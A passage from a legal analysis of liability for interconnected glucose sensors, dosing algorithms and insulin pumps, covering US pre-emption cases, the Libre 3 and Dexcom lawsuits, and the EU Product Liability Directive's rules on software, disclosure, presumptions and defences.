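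Logs can also help the patient prove that an alternative design would have worked. An expert could run a proposed plausibility check on the recorded readings and see whether it would have stopped the dose. That is much better evidence than an average detection rate, which gives only the chance that the check would have worked. The expert would need the version of B's software that was running at the time, and Dinerstein notes that old versions may be difficult to keep available.

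Novacheck and colleagues say that a log can prove the patient's case against the manufacturer as well as refute it. If B's algorithm estimated a 30% probability that the sensor was faulty and gave the full dose anyway, a record of that estimate would be strong evidence against B. B could avoid creating such a record by never estimating the probability, but the patient could then argue that the missing estimate was a design defect.

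It may also be unclear who has to preserve the data, because parts of it can be on the patient's phone and on several companies' servers. Novacheck and colleagues advise a company facing a lawsuit to quickly demand that the patient and the other manufacturers keep their records. Losing evidence can be costly. In a 2014 drug case, the judge told the jurors that they could draw negative conclusions from the missing evidence. The jury awarded $9 billion in punitive damages against two companies, including $6 billion against the one accused of losing evidence, though the court later reduced the total to $36.8 million.

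### Do FDA's special controls pre-empt state claims?

A device maker can sometimes defeat a lawsuit by arguing that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, the state law behind the claim. For medical devices, a federal statute forbids states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury's verdict can count as such a requirement if it penalises a company for a design that the FDA allowed.

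The Supreme Court has ruled that federal law pre-empts most claims over the highest-risk medical devices, which must go through premarket approval, a detailed FDA review of their design, manufacture and labelling. It has also ruled that claims can generally go ahead over devices that only have to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, as many medium-risk devices do.

Integrated glucose sensors fall in between. FDA cleared the first one, the Dexcom G6, as a new type of medium-risk device and wrote special controls for the category, including accuracy thresholds. In 2019, Novacheck and colleagues considered it an open question whether these controls pre-empt state claims. A federal court in Georgia could not resolve the question in 2021 because FDA had not yet codified the controls.

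In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana dismissed Dickson's claims against Dexcom, ruling that federal law preempted them. The court reasoned that FDA's classification of the G6 glucose monitor depended on compliance with specific requirements for its design and label. Dickson did not allege that Dexcom had broken any of these requirements or that her sensor had a manufacturing defect, so her claims would have required more than FDA did.

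The court allowed her to rewrite her failure-to-warn claim if she could point to new information about the risks. She had already argued that reported injuries rose from 226 in 2018 to 2,822 in 2023, but the court held that a growing number of reports was not enough. It told her to be prepared to cite specific studies. This may be hard for an individual patient, because the manufacturer usually has the best data.

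BCLP's *new developments in product liability law*, a law firm's note, calls the decision "path-breaking". Other courts do not have to follow it, and there is a reasonable argument against it. FDA's own regulation limits pre-emption to cases where specific federal requirements apply to the particular device. The special controls for glucose sensors mostly specify how accurate a sensor must be and how to test it, leaving the design to the company. The court did not compare each of Dickson's complaints about the design with a specific control.

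If other courts follow the ruling, the patient in the accident with A, B and C could not argue that A should have made a more accurate sensor than the rule requires. A claim that the particular sensor didn't meet a federal manufacturing requirement could still succeed, because state law would then require nothing beyond what federal law already does. FDA has separate special controls for algorithms and pumps, so a court would have to decide whether the controls that apply to B cover the missing plausibility check.

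The answer can also depend on the exact version of a device. In the Higginbottom case, Tandem argued that its pump had gone through premarket approval, which would give the company stronger protection. According to the complaint, one version was approved this way in 2018 and a later version was classified as medium-risk in 2019. Manufacturers still rely on the defence. Law360's *Mealey's Drugs & Devices* (2026) reports that in August, Medtronic asked a federal court in Washington State to dismiss a wrongful-death claim over an insulin pump as pre-empted.

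Patients may also have agreed to give up their right to a jury. Dexcom's terms of use for its phone app require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and Tandem told the court in the Higginbottom case that a state court had already sent four G6 cases to arbitration. The court in Dickson's case refused to enforce the clause. The sign-up screen mentioned only Dexcom's website and software, and patients can use the sensor without the app, so Dickson had no reason to think she was giving up claims about the sensor. A company whose algorithm runs only as a phone app might have a better chance of enforcing such a clause.

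### The Libre 3 lawsuits

The recall of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors has led to at least one wrongful-death suit and several proposed class actions. McCune Law Group (2026), which represents the family of Michael Ford, says it filed the wrongful-death suit in Alameda County, California, on 2 February. According to the firm's summary, the complaint alleges that Ford's sensor showed 68 mg/dL when his true glucose was 551, and that he ate sugar to correct the apparent low, went into cardiac arrest and died on 17 November 2025.

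In this case a person, not a pump, acted on the reading. A pump would probably have reduced or stopped his insulin. That also raises glucose, but more slowly than eating sugar does.

The suit alleges a manufacturing defect, and Abbott has said that one production line caused the false low readings. The family would still have to show that Ford's sensor had the defect and that the false reading caused his death. Abbott could argue that a glucose level of 551 was already so dangerous that the sugar made little difference. The family could reply that a correct reading would have led him to take insulin or get help.

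According to McCune Law Group, the complaint also alleges that Abbott knew about the defect from internal testing and did not disclose it until after Ford's death. The dates give this some support. An official alert gives a worldwide count of severe events as of 14 November, three days before Ford died, and Abbott announced the problem on 24 November. But the dates don't show when Abbott first understood the cause or how quickly it could have warned people.

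The proposed class actions mainly concern money customers spent on the sensors. *Class Action Lawsuit Claims Abbott Knowingly Sold Defective FreeStyle Libre 3* (2026) reports that the first plaintiff, Shroff, sued Abbott on 13 January, accusing it of knowingly selling sensors that gave falsely low readings. The *Shroff v Abbott Diabetes Care complaint* (2026) claims more than 100 class members and over $5 million, the minimums for bringing such a case in federal court. The *Tejada v Abbott Diabetes complaint* (2026), filed in the same court on 4 February, concerns Abbott's advertising about accuracy and customers who paid for sensors themselves. In March, Večernji list reported at least three class actions and said other users were planning to sue. No court seems to have ruled on any of these claims yet.

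Dexcom faces similar accusations. Mealey's *Firms Seek To Consolidate Glucose Monitoring Device Cases, Be Named Lead Counsel* (2026) describes four cases in San Diego with 25 plaintiffs, who allege that Dexcom called its monitors safe and accurate while knowing that their alerts could fail. If Dexcom again argues that FDA's special controls pre-empt the claims, these cases could show whether other courts agree with the ruling in Louisiana. The Ford family may have a better chance of overcoming a pre-emption defense than Dickson did, because a sensor that departed from its own design is less likely to have met the federal requirements.

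## Liability in the European Union

In the accident with companies A, B and C, a falsely high reading from A's sensor led B's algorithm to order too much insulin from C's pump. In the European Union, the patient would sue mainly under national laws that implement *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although several rules make this easier.

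The adopted text of the directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets out its rules in articles. The numbered recitals that introduce the articles help courts interpret them but don't create duties by themselves. Several recitals concern devices that depend on each other.

### Which law applies to which device

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the original date of 9 December, which would have left out products sold on that day. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which also makes manufacturers liable without fault. However, it lacks the new rules on disclosure and presumptions, and it left unclear what counts as a product.

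The date of sale, not the date of the accident, decides which law applies, so one accident can fall under both the old and new rules. People replace many glucose sensors every couple of weeks but keep a pump for years. If the accident happens in February 2027, the patient might sue A under the new rules over a sensor sold that January, and C under the old rules over a pump sold in 2024.

An update could move B's algorithm from the old law to the new. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product within the directive. If product safety law sets its own test of what is substantial, that test applies. Otherwise, under Article 4(18), the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must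 also add to the risk or change the hazard. An update that let the algorithm give correction doses without asking the patient might qualify, but one that only corrected a spelling mistake on the screen would not.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from about August, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and reports no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its new Act on 27 October. The Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed start date in Sweden. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had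 not yet published a draft.

These delays matter to patients because a directive is addressed to states and generally can't create duties between a patient and a company until a national law does so. A patient in a country that is late to adopt the directive may have to rely on the old national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

### Software and the manufacturer's control

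B can't argue, as it might in the US, that its algorithm is not a product. Article 4(1) defines "product" to include software, and under recital 13 it makes no difference whether the software is on a device or in the cloud.

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers publish a dosing algorithm and a patient installs it, the patient has no claim against them under the directive. But if a company builds the same code into a product it sells, recital 15 allows the patient to hold the company liable for the code's defects.

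B could also be liable for a false reading caused by a defect in A's sensor, even if B's algorithm was faultless. Under Article 8(1), a manufacturer is liable for a defective component that was integrated into its product, or connected to it, within the manufacturer's control. A component can be another company's device, and control includes authorising or consenting to the connection. B could therefore be liable if it consented to the use of A's sensor.

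Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting a component. B's list of compatible sensors may or may not amount to consent. A list of brands that happen to work looks like a recommendation, which is not enough on its own. If B tested A's sensor, signed a data agreement with A and blocked all other sensors, B would find it hard to deny that it had authorised the connection. This gives B some reason to avoid working closely with A, much as the US component-supplier rule gives A a reason to avoid working closely with B. In practice, the regulatory approvals for insulin systems would make this difficult.

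If B did not consent, the patient can still sue A over the sensor as a product in its own right, and B over any defect in the algorithm. If hospital staff connect devices in a way that no maker authorised, the hospital might count as a manufacturer, because Article 8(2) treats as the manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service. It is doubtful whether plugging two unmodified devices into a network is a "modification" of either.

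### Is a stream of readings a product?

If A's sensor is faulty, the sensor itself is a defective product, so the patient doesn't need to settle how the law classifies the stream of readings. That classification matters when the false value comes from a company that supplies only data, such as a cloud service that passes readings on to the pump. There are three possible classifications.

The stream could count as information, which Recital 13 excludes from the definition of a product, giving media files and e-books as examples. A reading such as "Glucose 280 at 02:00" is certainly information. A company that publishes measurements also can't foresee every use of them, and strict liability for every false number might discourage it from publishing any.

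The stream of glucose readings could be a related service, which Article 4(3) defines as a digital service without which the product could not perform one or more of its functions. Without the readings, the pump can't adjust its doses automatically. One example in recital 17 is the "continuous supply of traffic data in a navigation system", which is close to supplying glucose data to an insulin pump. A related service counts as a component, so its provider can be liable along with the manufacturer that controls the connection.

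Calling the stream itself a product is the weakest of the three. A reading is neither a physical object nor a program. The best argument for it is an analogy with digital manufacturing files, which are products because they control machines such as 3D printers. A glucose reading also leads a machine to act. But Article 4(2) covers only files used to produce a tangible item, and recital 16 confirms that digital files as such are not products.

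A live stream that a machine acts on is better classed as a related service, although courts have yet to decide the point. A defendant could try to combine the first two answers by arguing that supplying the data is a service but the content is only information. It would then be liable if the readings stopped, but not if they were false. This is a poor reading of recital 17, which extends liability to related services because they determine a product's safety as much as its physical parts do. A false reading can be more dangerous than a missing one, and the traffic data in the recital's example are information too.

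| Source of the false value | Probable status | Who could be liable under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A's sensor | Defective physical product | A, and B if it consented to the connection |
| Cloud service that B chose to relay readings | Related service, so a component | The service's provider and B |
| Public weather feed that a user connects to a heating controller | Service or information outside the maker's control | The controller's maker, but only if the controller should have coped with false data |
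| Table of old measurements in an e-book | Information | Nobody |

### What makes a connected device defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the expectations of the public at large, so it does not matter that this patient expected a perfect sensor. According to Recital 30, people can expect particularly high safety from life-sustaining medical devices.

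Courts must consider how other products, including connected ones, could foreseeably affect the product in question (Article 7(2)(d)). This helps the patient's claim against B, because B should foresee that its algorithm will receive false readings. Sensor makers publish error rates, and researchers have described compression lows and drug interference. An algorithm that gives a full correction after a jump of 160 mg/dL in five minutes may be defective even if the sensor caused the jump. Unlike in many US states, the patient does not formally have to present a reasonable alternative design, though doing so would still be persuasive.

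The same reasoning applies when data is lost. Under Recital 17, the directive does not cover internet access providers, but a product that relies on internet access can be defective if it does not stay safe when the connection fails. Article 7(2)(i) is also relevant to the opioid interlock, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

Some factors favour the companies. Under Article 7(3), a court can't find a product defective solely because a better one exists, so a competitor's newer plausibility check would not be enough to prove a defect. A's published error rates also affect what the public can expect, and a single badly wrong reading may fall within those rates. Under recital 31, however, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing every possible side effect.

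A recall counts as evidence of a defect under Article 7(2)(g), but under recital 34 it should not create a presumption of one. The rule for production faults is stronger, because under recital 30 a court can find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. In a case like the Libre 3 recall, where one production line caused the false low readings, a patient who had thrown the sensor away might still succeed with its serial number, but would first need proof that another sensor from that series was defective.

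### Disclosure of evidence

The companies hold most of the evidence about the accident. Under Article 9, once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. For B, the evidence would include the readings it received, the doses it ordered and the tests of its plausibility checks.

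Recital 42 extends this to documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying the available evidence. A court could therefore order B to turn raw logs into a readable table. It probably couldn't order B to calculate the probability of a sensor fault if the algorithm never did, because that would be new evidence.

Defendants can ask for evidence too. A would want the used sensor and any fingerstick results from that night, and B would want to know whether the patient had entered a meal or taken an extra dose.

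If the patient sues only B, A's records may be out of reach, since Article 9 covers the parties to the case. Germany has gone further by letting its courts also order suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman. These third parties can refuse in order to protect their trade secrets, and if they do not disclose evidence, the court does not presume that the defendant's product was defective.

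### Presumptions of defect and causation

In some situations, the court presumes what the patient would otherwise have to prove. Under Article 10(5), the defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

| Article | What the patient must show | What the court then presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
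| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

A false reading may not be an "obvious" malfunction. The example in recital 46 is a glass bottle that explodes, which anyone can recognise as a malfunction without laboratory tests. A sensor that reads 280 for two hours while a meter repeatedly shows 120 comes close to being that obvious, but a single false reading with no meter result from the same time does not.

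Causation is easier to prove once the patient has proved the defect. Dangerously low glucose is a typical result of a falsely high sensor reading in an automated system, so Article 10(3) should apply.

The last presumption is likely to matter most for connected devices. Recital 48 mentions innovative medical devices and machine learning as sources of complexity. The patient does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, but under Article 10(4) the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a term the directive doesn't define as a percentage.

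A problem remains when the evidence doesn't show which device failed. Suppose the court finds a 45% probability that the sensor was defective, a 35% probability that the algorithm was, and a 20% probability that neither was. If "likely" means more than 50%, the patient's claim against A fails, and so does a claim against B based on the algorithm alone. But if the sensor was within B's control, B is liable whether the sensor or the algorithm was defective, and the combined probability is 80%. A patient who can prove that B consented to the connection may therefore not need to prove which part failed, if the court is willing to add the two probabilities.

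A could rebut a presumption by testing the used sensor and showing that it still meets its specification. B could replay the recorded readings and show that even a good plausibility check would have accepted them.

The threshold may also vary between countries, although Article 3 forbids stricter or looser national rules unless the directive allows them. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulty might be enough. Reed Smith points out that the directive does not expressly permit this, and courts may have to decide whether the change is lawful.

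### Joint liability and recourse

If more than one company is liable for the same damage, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, a rule that most US states have limited or abolished. The patient can therefore collect the whole award from B, even if A is mostly responsible. B can then try to recover A's share under Article 14 and national law, but if A is bankrupt, B bears the loss. Under Article 13(2), the court may reduce the award if the patient was also at fault.

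The companies can still agree among themselves who will bear the cost, but Article 15 prevents them from using a contract to limit what they owe the patient. Under Article 12(2), if B was a small enterprise when it released its algorithm and C built the algorithm into its pump, C can agree not to recover its losses from B, though the patient could still sue B.

A third party's fault does not reduce the damages a company owes. If an attacker sends false readings by exploiting a security weakness that makes the sensor defective, the company can't deduct the attacker's share (Article 13(1)).

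Many makers of glucose sensors and pumps are American. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8(1)(c) lets the patient also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, so the patient does not have to pursue a company abroad.

These rights belong only to natural persons, and Article 6 excludes property used only for professional purposes. If a false level reading makes a storage tank overflow, an injured worker can claim under the directive, but the plant's owner can't use it to claim for the damaged equipment.

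### The defences

A might argue that the defect arose after sale, for example because the patient left the sensor in a hot car and the heat damaged its enzyme. Under Article 11(1)(c), A has to prove that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the sensor.

B will find this defence much harder to use. A manufacturer that can still send software updates keeps control of the product, and Article 11(2) removes the defence for defects caused by software, a related service or the lack of an update needed for safety, if these are within the manufacturer's control. For example, A might change its sensor's firmware in 2028, and the readings might then contain brief false spikes that B's algorithm was not designed to handle. B could be liable for not updating the algorithm, even though it was safe when sold and the directive does not oblige B to supply updates. If B did supply an update and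 the patient negligently failed to install it, the court can reduce the award. According to recital 32, the manufacturer of a product whose algorithm keeps learning remains liable for harmful behaviour that the product develops later.

The state of scientific knowledge is a defence only if nobody could have discovered the defect. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not to what the company knew. A could use this defence if a new drug interfered with its sensor in a way that no test could have revealed. B could hardly use it for a missing check on sudden jumps, because false readings are well documented. The relevant period continues as long as B controls the product, so B may lose the defence for a defect that nobody could discover in 2027 once someone publishes the necessary test in 2029. According to Reed Smith, Germany keeps the defence for most products, while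 Finland continues to exclude it.

Article 11(1)(f) exempts a component maker from liability if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. A could use this defence if its sensor performed as specified but B's algorithm treated the readings as more accurate than A had claimed.

Regulatory approval gives the companies much less protection than pre-emption can give in the US. To escape liability under Article 11(1)(d), the defendant must prove that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. A rule that sets a minimum accuracy doesn't prevent A from exceeding it. Matheson advises that approval and compliance are relevant but do not by themselves rule out a defect.

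### The Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act

Courts consider safety rules when they decide whether a product is defective, and a breach of those rules can trigger the presumption in Article 10(2)(b).

Under the Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, if devices are intended for use together, the whole combination, including the connection, must be safe and must not impair the devices' performance. The maker must state any restrictions on its use on the label or in the instructions. A company that sells several approved devices as one system must also declare that it has checked their compatibility. If B listed A's sensor as compatible without testing the connection, the patient would have a good argument that B had broken these rules. But the duty to make a combination "safe" is so general that proving a breach may be almost as hard as proving a defect.

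The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and to withstand errors and faults, including those arising from interaction with other systems. A false reading from another device is such a fault. The Act also requires these systems to record events automatically. Under recital 46 of the product liability directive, a product without legally required logs is presumed defective, so B would gain less by keeping no records. A fixed dosing formula written by engineers may not count as AI, in which case none of this would apply to it.

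These duties do not apply yet. The AI omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, such as safety components in water or electricity supply. For AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, which in the original Act included medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until then, a patient can't base the presumption on a breach of the Act's accuracy or robustness rules.

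### What remains for national negligence law

The product liability directive does not cover claims against a doctor who chose an unsuitable sensor or a hospital that ignored a recall. Article 2(4)(b) leaves these claims to national law, under which the patient usually has to prove fault.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some of these claims easier. It would have given people who sued for negligence over AI-caused harm access to evidence and a presumption about causation. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In a debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However,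 the AI Act does not itself give an injured patient a right to compensation.

The withdrawal makes little difference to claims against A, B and C, because all three make products and the new presumptions already apply to them. It matters more for claims against the hospital. If a hospital connected an AI system to monitors that it had failed to maintain, the patient would have to prove that failure and its effect on the system's decision under ordinary national rules. A plant owner claiming for damaged equipment is in the same position.

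National negligence law can also add to a claim against a manufacturer. IBF Solutions notes that in Germany, fault-based liability under section 823(1) of the Civil Code exists alongside strict product liability. It describes this as particularly relevant after sale, a period it says EU product liability law does not cover. Article 11(2) has changed that for software under the manufacturer's control, but a German patient could still need section 823(1) if A learned of a hardware fault after selling the sensor and was slow to warn users.
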